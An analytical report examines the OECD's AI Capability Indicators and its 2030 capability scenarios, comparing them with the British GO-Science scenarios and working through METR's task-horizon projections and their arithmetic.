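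The steps can differ from scale to scale, as in the treatment of hallucination. On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, AI overcomes hallucination at level 5. Critical thinking, which would help a system avoid inventing facts, also first appears at level 5 on the language scale. Both are two steps above the AI of 2024. A closely related advance, the ability to critically evaluate one's own knowledge, appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale, one step above the AI of 2024.

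Differences between the OECD's scales could make a forecast contradict itself. A 2030 profile could give AI a 3 for metacognition, meaning it can evaluate what it knows, and a 4 for knowledge, meaning it still hallucinates. Both might be true if AI caught some of its errors and missed others, but a hospital or a court using the profile would be unsure how far to trust AI's answers. The OECD attributes the mismatch to its experts' different views of how hard the problem is, and says it may need to harmonise the scales.

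### A profile that no single system has

Each score describes the best AI in that category, so the scores can come from different systems. Creativity scored 3 because AlphaZero found surprising strategies in games such as chess. The OECD rates typical language models at 2 for creativity because they depend so heavily on what people have already written. Problem solving scored 2 because of logic programs, while language models were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could reliably handle.

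The OECD states that the nine scores reflect the general state of the art. No single machine that existed in 2024 had all the abilities they describe. Such a machine would converse like GPT-4o, plan like a logistics program and invent strategies like AlphaZero. The OECD warns that developers may find it hard to integrate abilities from narrow applications into one general system.

This affects forecasts in two ways. A score can rise when a different kind of system takes the lead, as would happen in problem solving if language models became reliable enough to overtake logic programs. That change would have been hard to predict from the past progress of logic programs. A score can also rise because someone combines existing systems. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body, and AIBO had a body but weak problem-solving skills. A robot that combined their strengths might score higher for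 social interaction than either, without an advance in either technology.

A single system could become much more useful by catching up with specialised programs, without changing the published scores. A forecaster who tracked only the highest score in each category would miss this improvement, even though an office that wants one assistant for everything would notice it.

### One date and no trend

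The OECD has published only one set of scores, which reveals little about how fast AI is improving in each category. For example, creativity and language both scored 3. The creativity score was based on an ability that AlphaZero showed in 2017, seven years before the experts awarded the score. Language models reached a 3 much more recently, so AI may have been at that level in creativity for years before it got there in language.

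The OECD could rate older systems on the same scales, and has already rated some. For instance, it places Apple's Siri at level 2 for language, below ChatGPT. But tracking progress this way would require more consistent ratings than the current ones. In its detailed account of the metacognition scale, the OECD puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both released by early 2023, at "levels 2-3". Its overview gives the best language models of November 2024 a 2. It is more likely that the two sets of judgements differed by a fraction of a level than that AI made no progress in metacognition during that time or got worse. Because the scale has only five levels, a disagreement of that size can hide several years of progress or show progress that didn't happen.

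The OECD does not appear to have re-scored AI since. Alongside the update planned for early 2026, it had intended to start a monthly survey of experts on abilities without good public tests. In its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* in early 2026, the OECD still listed updating the indicators as a priority for the year and asked researchers for benchmarks and evaluations. The project's home page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed publications up to 26 May 2026, none of which was a new set of ratings.

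The experts' ratings from November 2024 don't cover some important later systems. The OECD left AI agents released in 2025 for the next edition. Agents carry out a series of actions, such as searching the web or editing files, without a person directing each step. They are especially relevant to metacognition, because an agent has to detect when its plan isn't working. GPT-6 Astra, the model that steered a robot around an unfamiliar kitchen, came out nearly two years after the ratings. A forecaster who starts from these scores today therefore also has to estimate how much AI has changed since November 2024.

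### How the AI Exposure Measure uses the scores

In May 2026 the OECD published the AI Exposure Measure, which compares AI with the requirements of people's jobs. It gives each of roughly 900 occupations a value on an AI Capability Gap index, where a smaller gap means more exposure.

The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*, published with the scales in 2025, describes how job experts could judge what level a sample of occupations and tasks requires. The OECD would then use AI and statistical methods to extend those judgements to other occupations and tasks. In one example, a teacher adapts lessons to pupils' different needs, which the OECD tentatively put at level 5 for language, 5 for social interaction and 4 for problem solving. AI's November 2024 scores were two levels lower for language and problem solving, and three levels lower for social interaction.

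At the other end, billing clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers have gaps at or near zero, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but LPL’s chief economist sees potential* (2026). These are the overall gaps it reported for several groups of occupations:

| Occupational group | Overall gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
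| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

An index with values such as 0.8 and 6.4 treats differences between levels as quantities, although the scales only rank them. The order of the groups could change if the OECD spaced its levels differently. The groups at the extremes would probably stay where they are, since a clerk whose job demands no more than AI can already do has no gap under any spacing. The difference between production and sales deserves little weight.

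A single total also doesn't show which ability is missing, so the separate gaps are more useful for planning. The total gap for food preparation and serving is less than half that for legal work, but setting a table is a level 3 manipulation task and the OECD rated AI at level 2. That one missing level could be enough to keep a robot out of a restaurant, while a lawyer could hand many separate tasks to a language model despite the much larger total gap. The OECD finds that some occupations are more exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision.

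The OECD's ranking differs from other recent ones, perhaps partly because it measures exposure differently. It puts chief executives, judges and lawyers among the least exposed, whereas newer indicators based on AI capabilities tend to find high exposure in analytical and managerial jobs, according to *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief by the ILO, the United Nations labour agency. The ILO describes exposure as the extent to which AI can substitute for people in specific tasks, while the OECD compares AI with everything an occupation requires. A job can have many tasks that AI could do and still require a few abilities far beyond it.

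The comparison also matches a job done by one person, such as a clerk's, against a composite of the best AI systems in nine categories. A gap of zero therefore shows that AI has reached every level the job requires, though not necessarily in a single system that an employer could buy.

The OECD describes the measure as a comparison with "current AI capabilities", but its summary doesn't say when those capabilities were rated. The OECD has published only the November 2024 scores, so the measure almost certainly uses those, which would have been 18 months old when the measure appeared. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in an analysis published by the AI company Cohere, describe how a set of exposure scores from 2023 became a central input to the debate about the future of work, and how its limitations grew as people applied it further from the time and place of the original calculation.

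The OECD measure uses scores from November 2024, and their age could matter a good deal. InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive abilities advance by just one level, high exposure spreads from clerical work to computing and mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. If AI's score in any category has risen since November 2024, the list of exposed occupations may already have changed. The OECD designed the measure to be updated, and Digital Watch reports that future versions may use scenarios. An analyst could then replace the 2024 scores with a profile for 2030 and see which gaps would close.

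## How category scores are combined into scenarios

A profile for 2030 needs nine scores that could plausibly occur together. This means deciding, for example, whether AI that handles language at level 4 would also solve problems at level 4, and whether robots would be working outside factories by then. Hobbs and colleagues first wrote four main scenarios in which the categories speed up or slow down together, then added variants in which some categories diverge from the rest.

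### The four main scenarios

These are the scores in each scenario, next to the OECD's ratings from late 2024:

| Category | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
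| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each of the four main scenarios sets all nine scores, and every score either stays the same or rises from "stalls" to "accelerates". The scenarios therefore work like a single scale for the overall pace of AI.

Most of the causes also apply to AI as a whole. Progress stalls if, after 2025, larger models and more reasoning training stop producing better AI, or if developers can't get the computing power, data or money to continue. No invention comparable to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, restarts it. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

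Progress slows if the same methods still work but yield less for each extra dollar. Investors then become more cautious, and developers run into shortages of energy, data and infrastructure. The analogy is antibiotic discovery, which was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and slowed once researchers had found the antibiotics that were easiest to discover.

For progress to continue, developers have to keep enlarging their training runs at the current rate or find new algorithms that bring equal gains. Computer chips improved at a similarly steady pace under Moore's law, doubling in power roughly every two years for five decades. Progress accelerates if these gains combine with new breakthroughs and with AI systems that do a growing share of AI development. DNA sequencing accelerated in a similar way between 2000 and 2020, when a series of new techniques cut costs at an ever faster rate.

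Politics and public opinion could lead to any of the four scenarios. A government might stall AI progress deliberately or by accident, and progress could also stall for technical reasons while investment stays high.

The "stalls" column repeats the 2024 ratings exactly, although Hobbs and colleagues say that AI in this scenario closely resembles the best systems of 2025. Both can be true only if no category rose a level during 2025, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The column may have been too low from the start. In the stalling scenario, AI in 2030 completes coding tasks of about four hours half the time. But GO-Science reports that METR, an organisation that measures task horizons, had already put the figure at 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. This comparison covers only coding, and AI could still stall in other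 categories or at a higher level.

### Whether the categories keep their relative pace

The main scenarios differ only in the overall speed of progress. This depends on the assumption that the relative rates of progress in different capabilities stay roughly in line with current trends. If problem solving is improving faster than robotics today, for example, it continues to do so in every main scenario.

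These rates are judgements because there is only one set of published scores. A note to the assumption cites the paper's annex on task-length trends, which cover seven kinds of task, including mathematics, coding, driving and work with a simulated robot arm. None of the trends directly measures social interaction, creativity or long-term memory.

The scores can't confirm the assumption either, because they are given in whole levels. Language rises by one level in both the slowing and the continuing scenario. The table would look the same even if AI only just reached level 4 in the slowing scenario and came close to level 5 in the continuing one. An education ministry interested only in language and social interaction would find identical scores in both scenarios. It would have to read the descriptions to learn that AI in the slowing scenario is fluent with one person at a time but manages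 only simple exchanges in a group, while in the continuing scenario it can maintain lasting relationships with several people.

Levels on different scales aren't comparable. In the continuing scenario, metacognition rises two levels and language rises one, but this doesn't mean that AI will get better at monitoring its own reasoning twice as fast as it gets better at language. In fact, the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected language and reasoning on well-defined tasks to be among the fastest abilities to improve, and metacognition and long-term planning to be among the slower ones.

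The scales probably explain much of this. AI can't reach level 5 in language without lifelong learning and critical thinking, and in the continuing scenario it still lacks fully flexible continual learning, so its language score stops at 4 however well it writes. Metacognition started a level lower, and the OECD's description of level 4 on that scale doesn't require this kind of learning.

The top of the scale has a similar effect when progress accelerates. All seven non-physical categories reach 5, so each category's rise depends only on where it started. Social interaction gains three levels and language gains two. Manipulation also gains two, although general-purpose robots still largely lag behind people in this scenario.

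The assumption also doesn't fit well with the reasons progress might speed up or slow down. If progress slows because reasoning training works only where answers are easy to verify, mathematics and coding could keep improving while social skills stall. A shortage of computing power would probably hold back more categories at once. If AI systems take over much of the work of writing AI software, research on language models could speed up a lot without producing much of the movement data that robots need. Because the reason for a change of pace partly determines which categories it affects, a forecaster can't safely choose an overall pace first and then derive each category's pace from it.

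### The interviews and the missing probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues chose their nine interviewees for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. Eight worked at universities in Europe, Asia, and North and South America, and the ninth, Jonas Sandbrink, worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. None came from the companies that build the leading models, and none was a psychologist, although several of the nine categories come from psychology.

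The interviewees answered eight questions, which covered what AI would reliably achieve by 2030, what it would still be unable to do reliably, how much human involvement it would need, and what evidence supported or contradicted their expectations. One question directly addressed the assumption about relative rates by asking whether different capabilities would improve together or at different rates, and why.

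The experts expected quick progress in language, structured reasoning, specialist knowledge, AI agents that work in digital environments, and combining text, images, video and sensor data. They expected slower progress in creativity, physical tasks, and open-ended or highly social tasks, where small errors build up and much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten.

Some of them thought more reinforcement learning and longer tasks could make AI more creative, while others thought the design of current systems fundamentally limits its creativity. They were also unsure whether general-purpose systems would dominate or specialised ones would prove more effective. This uncertainty affects how to read any profile, since its scores can come from different systems.

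The paper summarises the experts' answers as a group, so a reader can't see what any one expert expected for vision, for example, or how far apart the nine were. There is also no formula that turns the answers into scores, and Hobbs and colleagues describe the scores as hypothetical. After the interviews, the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the scenarios and the authors refined them. This review was a useful check on plausibility, but it was hardly independent, since the same group had discussed the design at its meeting in March 2025.

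The paper assigns no probabilities, partly because the experts had low confidence in their own predictions. They also disagreed widely about the extremes, with some considering even superintelligence plausible by 2030 and others doubting that AI would match people within decades. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the scenarios. They added that the scenarios could follow one another, for example if AI advanced rapidly until 2027 and then plateaued.

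Without probabilities, four columns side by side look equally likely, even though the experts' expectations for 2030 fell in the middle two. A planner who treats "stalls" and "continues" as equally likely is assigning probabilities without evidence.

Probabilities for whole scenarios wouldn't have helped much, however. The chance that all nine scores turn out exactly as listed is tiny, because missing by one level in one category makes the profile wrong. It would be more useful to ask each expert for the chance that manipulation reaches level 3 by 2030, and then repeat the question for other categories and levels. A care ministry could do more with the manipulation estimate than with the likelihood that "progress continues", and the experts could later check their estimates against what happened.

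### How the variants differ

The variants drop the assumption that the categories keep their relative pace. Each one starts from a main scenario and changes some of its scores:

| Variant | Starts from | Scores that change | What would bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a Narrow Tool | Stalls | Problem solving from 2 to 3 | Reasoning training works for tasks such as coding and mathematics but doesn't carry over to others |
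| Simple AI Agents | Stalls | Metacognition from 2 to 3 | Developers train existing models to check their own strategy and progress |
| Simple Robots | Slows | Manipulation and robotic intelligence from 2 to 3 | New methods give robots some of the flexibility that language models have with text |
| Socially-Limited AI | Slows | Social interaction from 3 to 2 | AI can't learn about people quickly enough as it deals with them |
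| Digital-Only AI | Continues | Vision from 4 to 3; manipulation and robotic intelligence from 3 to 2 | Physical abilities fall even further behind than they are today |
| AGI | Accelerates | Manipulation and robotic intelligence from 4 to 5 | Developers apply general-purpose training to physical tasks more widely, and robots catch up |
| Superintelligence | Accelerates | The seven other categories from 5 to above 5; manipulation and robotic intelligence from 4 to 5 | Further breakthroughs, more help from AI in research, or larger training runs |

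There is also an eighth variant, Forgetful AI, in which weak memory holds back two other categories.

The two stalling variants each raise a single score by one level, but they describe quite different products. A narrow tool might prove theorems, help a doctor with a diagnosis or design a material, but it can't chain tasks together toward a larger goal, so a person has to set each one. A simple agent is no better at hard problems than the AI of 2024, but it can detect when its plan isn't working, so people can leave it to do simple errands on a computer.

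The score for the narrow tool is generous, because level 3 in problem solving on the OECD's scale requires AI to start from a situation described in everyday language and handle it reliably. Software that excels at coding and mathematics but generalises poorly might not qualify. In this variant, AI has become much better at a few kinds of problem and no better at the rest, which the scale has no way to record.

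In the Socially-Limited AI scenario, AI is better at analysing social situations than at taking part in them. It keeps improving at discussing relationships in text, but it still struggles in conversations among several people, forgets what it has learnt about the people involved, and can't keep a consistent persona when someone is hostile or vulnerable. A company could use such a system to draft replies to complaints, but would be unwise to let it chair a meeting about those complaints.

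In Digital-Only AI, the vision score falls along with the two robotics scores because interpreting cluttered real-world scenes is part of what makes robotics difficult. The other six scores are the same as in the main scenario, so the difference between the two scenarios would barely affect an accountancy firm but would greatly affect a removals company.

AGI and superintelligence extend the accelerating scenario to higher levels of capability. Definitions of AGI vary, but Hobbs and colleagues define it simply as AI that is at least as capable as people on all nine scales. A superintelligent system might do the same intellectual work as people but faster, more accurately or on a larger scale, or it might do work that nobody can do now. The scales end at human level, so a system slightly better than people would get the same score, "above 5", as one vastly better.

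Simple Robots combines the physical scores of the continuing scenario with the slowing scenario's scores for everything else. Digital-Only AI takes its physical scores from the slowing scenario and the rest from the continuing one. In effect, these variants replace the single level of progress with two, one for physical abilities and one for everything else. AGI fits the same pattern, with both levels at their highest.

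The set has a serious gap because no profile combines human-level thinking with robots still at level 2 or 3. Both variants of the accelerating scenario raise the physical scores, and none lowers them. The missing combination is plausible if AI speeds up software research while robots remain short of data. It would matter a great deal to a care home, which might have excellent digital planning and record-keeping but still need people to lift and dress its residents.

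The two physical categories, manipulation and robotic intelligence, also have identical scores in every scenario and variant. The scenarios therefore don't distinguish a machine that knows which plate to fetch but often drops it from one with excellent hands but poor judgement, a difference that matters a lot for planning.

### Twelve profiles out of nearly two million

Nine categories with five levels each allow 5⁹ = 1,953,125 profiles. The paper describes twelve, one for each of its four main scenarios and eight variants. One of the twelve, superintelligence, goes beyond the top of the scales.

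Most of the other profiles can be ignored if AI keeps the abilities it had in 2024. The four categories that started at 3 can then finish at 3, 4 or 5, and the five that started at 2 can finish anywhere from 2 to 5, which leaves 3⁴ × 4⁵ = 82,944 profiles. If no category rises by more than one level, 2⁹ = 512 profiles still remain.

Nobody could write or use that many scenarios, so the problem is how to choose a few. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their set isn't exhaustive. Their foresight methods included trend analysis and horizon scanning (looking for early signs of change), neither of which is a systematic search through the possible combinations.

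General morphological analysis breaks a problem into several uncertainties, lists the possible outcomes for each, and removes combinations of outcomes that contradict each other. The 2023 exercise behind GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) used this method, with contributions from more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government.

GO-Science began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: AI's capability, who owns it and has access to it, its safety, how widely people use it, and the level of global co-operation. Each of the five had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. For instance, a few large companies could tightly control access, or it could be open to many smaller developers.

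The team then checked each pair of outcomes from different uncertainties to see whether both could sensibly occur together. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 40 pairs to check. If the experts had decided, for example, that highly capable AI would never coexist with low use, that would have removed 8 of the 32 combinations, one for each way that access, safety and co-operation could turn out. A few rejections can therefore shrink the set quickly. In the actual exercise, 13 combinations remained, and experts voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough to develop into stories.

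The resulting scenarios ranged from "AI Disappoints", in which progress is slower than many people expected, to "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", in which one system may have become so general that nobody can evaluate it fully. GO-Science deliberately left out largely benign futures because it wanted scenarios that would stress-test policies. The final five are therefore not necessarily the five most likely.

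The method has weaknesses. Wrongly rejecting a pair of outcomes removes a quarter of the possible futures. Checking outcomes in pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three or more outcomes combine. GO-Science itself called the two-ended scales unrealistic, but used them to keep the number of possible futures manageable until the team could add detail back in the written stories.

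Even so, the OECD could use the same procedure on its nine categories. They form 36 pairs, and with five levels in each category, every pair has 25 combinations, so experts would have 900 combinations to consider. That is a lot of work but feasible, and each rejection would remove 5⁷ = 78,125 profiles. The main benefit would be a written record of which combinations the experts ruled out and why. Readers could then tell whether a scenario with human-level thinking and poor robots was missing because the experts considered it impossible or because nobody had thought to include it.

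### The British scenarios of 2026

The GO-Science update of June 2026 kept the method but separated labour displacement from adoption, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. It also replaced the two extreme outcomes with scores from 1 to 5. A higher score means more capable AI, wider access, better security, more use, more displacement of workers or more co-operation between countries.

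| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global co-operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The five scenarios use three capability settings, each described in an annex as a trajectory. Progress has slowed in Trajectory 1, continued in Trajectory 2 and taken off in Trajectory 3. These correspond roughly to three of the OECD's main scenarios, but GO-Science has no equivalent of the OECD's "stalls" scenario. Even a capability score of 1 means AI that is substantially better than the systems of 2026.

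The single capability score covers abilities that vary a good deal by category. In Trajectory 1, AI beats experts at software engineering and writes nearly all code, while robots carry out repetitive tasks in controlled places such as factories. AI can adapt in basic ways after deployment but is poor at retaining new skills. In Trajectory 2, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. It learns from experience with the help of stored knowledge and regular automated retraining. Robots handle some tasks in ordinary surroundings but are still uncommon outside industry. In Trajectory 3, AI learns continuously and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and robots manage complex work in many industries.

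Software is therefore ahead of robots in all three trajectories, which differ in how far software and robots have advanced. GO-Science has no trajectory in which robots catch up with software, and none in which software advances rapidly while robots remain confined to factories. It made a similar choice in 2023, when the upper end of its capability scale described AI that could both improve itself and act in the physical world.

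The British and OECD scenarios agree closely about robots, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently. Both describe fast progress in the same words: "AI-guided robots can handle complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments". GO-Science also lists Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, and José Hernández-Orallo, who worked on the OECD's metacognition scale, among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed its scenarios. The OECD paper is more cautious, adding that robots still largely lag behind people unless developers have built them for a specific role.

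### Nine categories or one axis

Using a single axis for AI capability leaves room for the scenarios to vary in other factors that shape AI's effects. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same AI capabilities, but labour displacement scores 2 in the first and 4 in the second. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many roles that people could do remotely, and only half of displaced workers find new jobs. This contrast is more useful to an employment ministry than one between scenarios that differ by one level in creativity.

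Adding detail about capability to such a scheme multiplies the number of possible combinations. Six uncertainties with five points each allow 15,625. Replacing the capability axis with the OECD's nine categories would raise the total to 5¹⁴, or about 6.1 billion, but officials would still need a set small enough to discuss in an afternoon.

The OECD's four main scenarios are also simple enough to use on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on AI and its risks, includes them in collaboration with the OECD. It presents all four as plausible by 2030 and describes them in practical terms. If progress stalls, for example, AI can quickly do tasks that would take people hours, but it still makes things up and needs detailed prompting and review. The report also describes what could lead to a stall, such as diminishing returns from larger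 training runs or a sharp drop in investment. Its writing team had also contributed to the OECD paper, so its use of the scenarios isn't independent confirmation of them.

A single overall scale is enough for a reader who wants to know roughly how far AI might go. Nine separate categories become worthwhile when a decision depends on one ability getting ahead of another. For those decisions, the useful information is in the variants, because all nine categories move together in the main scenarios.

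A single axis for AI capability can easily hide a case where software advances much further than robotics, as happened when Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the GO-Science scenarios to test its own plans. The department assumed high AI capability because it was more interested in how the health and care system would use AI, and it kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That assumption is reasonable for diagnosis or paperwork, but in all three scenarios robots have also begun to work in ordinary surroundings. The department therefore has no scenario in which software transforms its offices while care homes get almost no help from robots.

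A department in this position could replace the nine categories with two, digital work and physical work, and give each the three levels that GO-Science has already described. That makes nine combinations, few enough to check by hand. Most of the text is already in the annex, so officials could combine the software from Trajectory 3 with the robots from Trajectory 1 and consider who would look after the residents.

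## How task-length trends are projected to 2030

An ordinal scale can't measure speed, so for each scenario Hobbs and colleagues also estimate the length of tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030. They do this for seven kinds of task. If progress continues, for example, they estimate 24 days for software tasks and two days for tasks with a simulated robot arm.

Most of the projections' starting points come from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR's first study of task horizons, published a few months earlier, covered only software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. On those tasks, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. The follow-up examined whether other kinds of work showed similar trends.

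### How METR turned test scores into minutes

METR took nine existing benchmarks with public scores, estimated how long each task takes a person, and fitted a curve. The curve assumes that AI fails more often as tasks get longer. If h is the horizon and t is the time a task takes a person, then leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests,

odds of failure = e^(β × log₂(t/h)).

When t equals h, the system succeeds half the time. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averaged about 0.6 on METR's software tasks, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A system with a one-hour horizon would then complete about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

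Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon and the slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce the score. This works best when the horizon is close to the typical length of the tasks. If every task in a benchmark takes ten minutes and an AI system gets 90% of them right, a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of about two hours, though the system has never attempted anything longer than ten minutes. A slope of 1.2 gives 36 minutes.

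On some benchmarks, length has little effect on whether a model succeeds. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend puts its horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of how well it understands video. METR left video out of its main results for this reason. It also found that the price of a freelance coding job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

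Among the remaining benchmarks, METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential. Science questions, mathematics and coding mostly had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, with doubling times of two to six months. Computer use had far shorter horizons, about two years behind, but was improving at a similar rate. Driving was improving much more slowly.

### The seven starting points

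The OECD's starting values appear below, with METR's source for the human times.

| Task and benchmark | 50% horizon (minutes) | Doubling time (months) | Where the human times came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 741 | 2.5 | Two experts' time annotations for each question |
| Mathematics (Mock AIME) | 119 | 2.9 | Estimates of how to divide a 180-minute exam among 15 questions |
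| Software (METR's own tasks) | 137 | 7 | Mostly timed attempts by professionals; estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks |
| Driving (Tesla FSD) | 93 | 20 | Distance between driver interventions, converted at assumed speeds |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 1.8 | 4 | Length of demonstrations, adjusted for human failures |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 2.5 | 5 | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Simulated robot arm (RLBench) | 1.8 | 6 | Length of demonstrations for 18 tasks |

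The science figure is probably the weakest. It implies that AI has an even chance of correctly answering a question that takes an expert more than 12 hours, a strange inference from a multiple-choice exam. METR found that the best models did only slightly worse on the longer questions than on the shorter ones, so their horizons could not be measured robustly. A doubling time calculated from such horizons is not robust either.

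For mathematics, METR assumed that the hardest question on an exam takes five times as long as the easiest, then adjusted the times based on how often strong students get each question right. Thomas Kwa, who made the estimates, had taken the exam four times at school. His assumptions are reasonable, but a different spread of times would change the trend.

The driving figure comes from drivers who report how far Tesla's driver-assistance software travels before they have to take over. To convert distances into times, METR assumed speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If interventions happen at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is the average time between them multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69, so a horizon of 93 minutes corresponds to an average of 134 minutes between interventions. Drivers may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well. METR thinks Waymo,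 which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data.

Computer use has a better starting value because the horizon is close to the length of the actual tasks. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI*, people take a median of about 112 seconds on OSWorld tasks and complete about 73% of them, while the best AI systems in 2025 completed a little over 40%. But more than 75% of the failures in one sample involved clicking in the wrong place, so better mouse control could lengthen the horizon substantially even if AI didn't get better at planning.

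The software row has the best data, but its seven-month doubling time is an average since 2019, a different period from the other rows. In its comparison, METR found that the doubling time for the same software tasks had been about four months since 2024, similar to the recent rates it found for computer use. Software therefore looks slower than computer use, web navigation and the robot arm in the OECD table mainly because its figure is an older average over a longer period.

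This affects the projections for 2030. If progress continues, Hobbs and colleagues project task lengths of more than a month for computer use and 24 days for software. Computer use would then have overtaken software, even though its task length in 2025 was less than two minutes, compared with two hours for software. That could happen, but the table offers little reason to expect it.

### The four growth rules

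The rules that Hobbs and colleagues describe in words can easily be written as formulas, where L₀ is the starting horizon, d is the doubling time and T is the number of months projected. After n doublings, the horizon is L₀ × 2ⁿ. The method for finding n differs by scenario.

| Scenario | Rule | Number of doublings, n |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | The horizon doubles once more, then stays there | 1 |
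| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | ln(1 + 0.3T/d) / ln 1.3 |
| Continues | Each doubling takes the same time | T/d |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | ln(1 − 0.1T/d) / ln 0.9 |

In the slowing scenario, the first doubling takes d months and each later doubling takes 1.3 times as long as the one before, so n doublings take d × (1.3ⁿ − 1)/0.3 months in total. Setting this equal to T and solving for n gives the formula in the table.

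The accelerating scenario works the same way, with successive doublings taking d, 0.9d, 0.81d months and so on. This infinite series adds up to 10d months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon after 70 months for software and 200 months for driving.

Hobbs and colleagues don't state how many months they projected, but their software figures fit T = 56, the number of months from October 2025, when they stopped collecting information, to June 2030.

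- **Stalls:** 2 × 137 = 274 minutes, or 4.6 hours.
- **Slows:** n = ln 3.4 / ln 1.3 = 4.66, which multiplies the horizon by about 25 and gives 58 hours, or 2.4 days.
- **Continues:** n = 56/7 = 8, which multiplies it by 256 and gives 585 hours, or 24 days.
- **Accelerates:** n = ln 0.2 / ln 0.9 = 15.3, which multiplies it by almost 40,000 and gives more than ten years.

The paper reports these as 4 hours, 2 days, 24 days and ">1 month". It gives no exact figure beyond a month because Hobbs and colleagues assume that the measure doesn't work for longer tasks.

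The days in these projections are 24 hours long, so 24 days is about 580 hours of human work, or almost 15 forty-hour weeks. Reading "24 days" as about five working weeks underestimates the projection by a factor of three. Similarly, "2 days" in the slowing scenario is about a week and a half of work. The written description of the continuing scenario refers to professional tasks that take a person roughly a month. If that means a working month of about 170 hours, AI would reach that task length by mid-2029, a year before the date of the scenario.

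The projected task length for 2030 depends heavily on the doubling time. A doubling time of seven months gives 24 days, six months gives 61 days, and eight months gives 12 days. The four-month doubling time that METR had already reported for recent software progress gives more than four years. All of these projections assume that progress continues, yet they differ more from one another than the paper's slowing and continuing scenarios do.

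Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% in the accelerating scenario "relatively arbitrary". They estimate that the same scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster, in 2034 if each were 3% faster, and by 2037 with no acceleration. They don't define the level of AI that counts as arrival, but the dates all fit a threshold of about 20 doublings of the horizon, a million-fold increase.

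### Which of the other figures can be reproduced

Applying the same 56 months to all seven tasks gives mixed results. Each cell below shows the published figure, with the recalculated one in brackets.

| Task | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 1 day (25 hours) | >1 month (114 days) | 1 month (7,800 years) | >1 month (infinite) |
| Mathematics | 3 hours (4.0 hours) | 17 days (13 days) | >1 month (147 years) | >1 month (infinite) |
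| Software | 4 hours (4.6 hours) | 2 days (2.4 days) | 24 days (24.4 days) | >1 month (10 years) |
| Driving | 3 hours (3.1 hours) | 10 hours (7.8 hours) | 1 day (10.8 hours) | 1 day (13.5 hours) |
| Computer use | 3 minutes (3.6 minutes) | 3 hours (2.3 hours) | >1 month (20 days) | >1 month (infinite) |
| Web navigation | 4 minutes (5.0 minutes) | 1 hour (2.0 hours) | 14 days (4.1 days) | >1 month (infinite) |
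| Simulated robot arm | 3 minutes (3.6 minutes) | 1 hour (1.0 hour) | 2 days (19 hours) | >1 month (190 years) |

The figures in the stalling column are consistent if Hobbs and colleagues rounded everything down and the true starting value for web navigation was just under 2.5 minutes. The software figures are consistent in every column.

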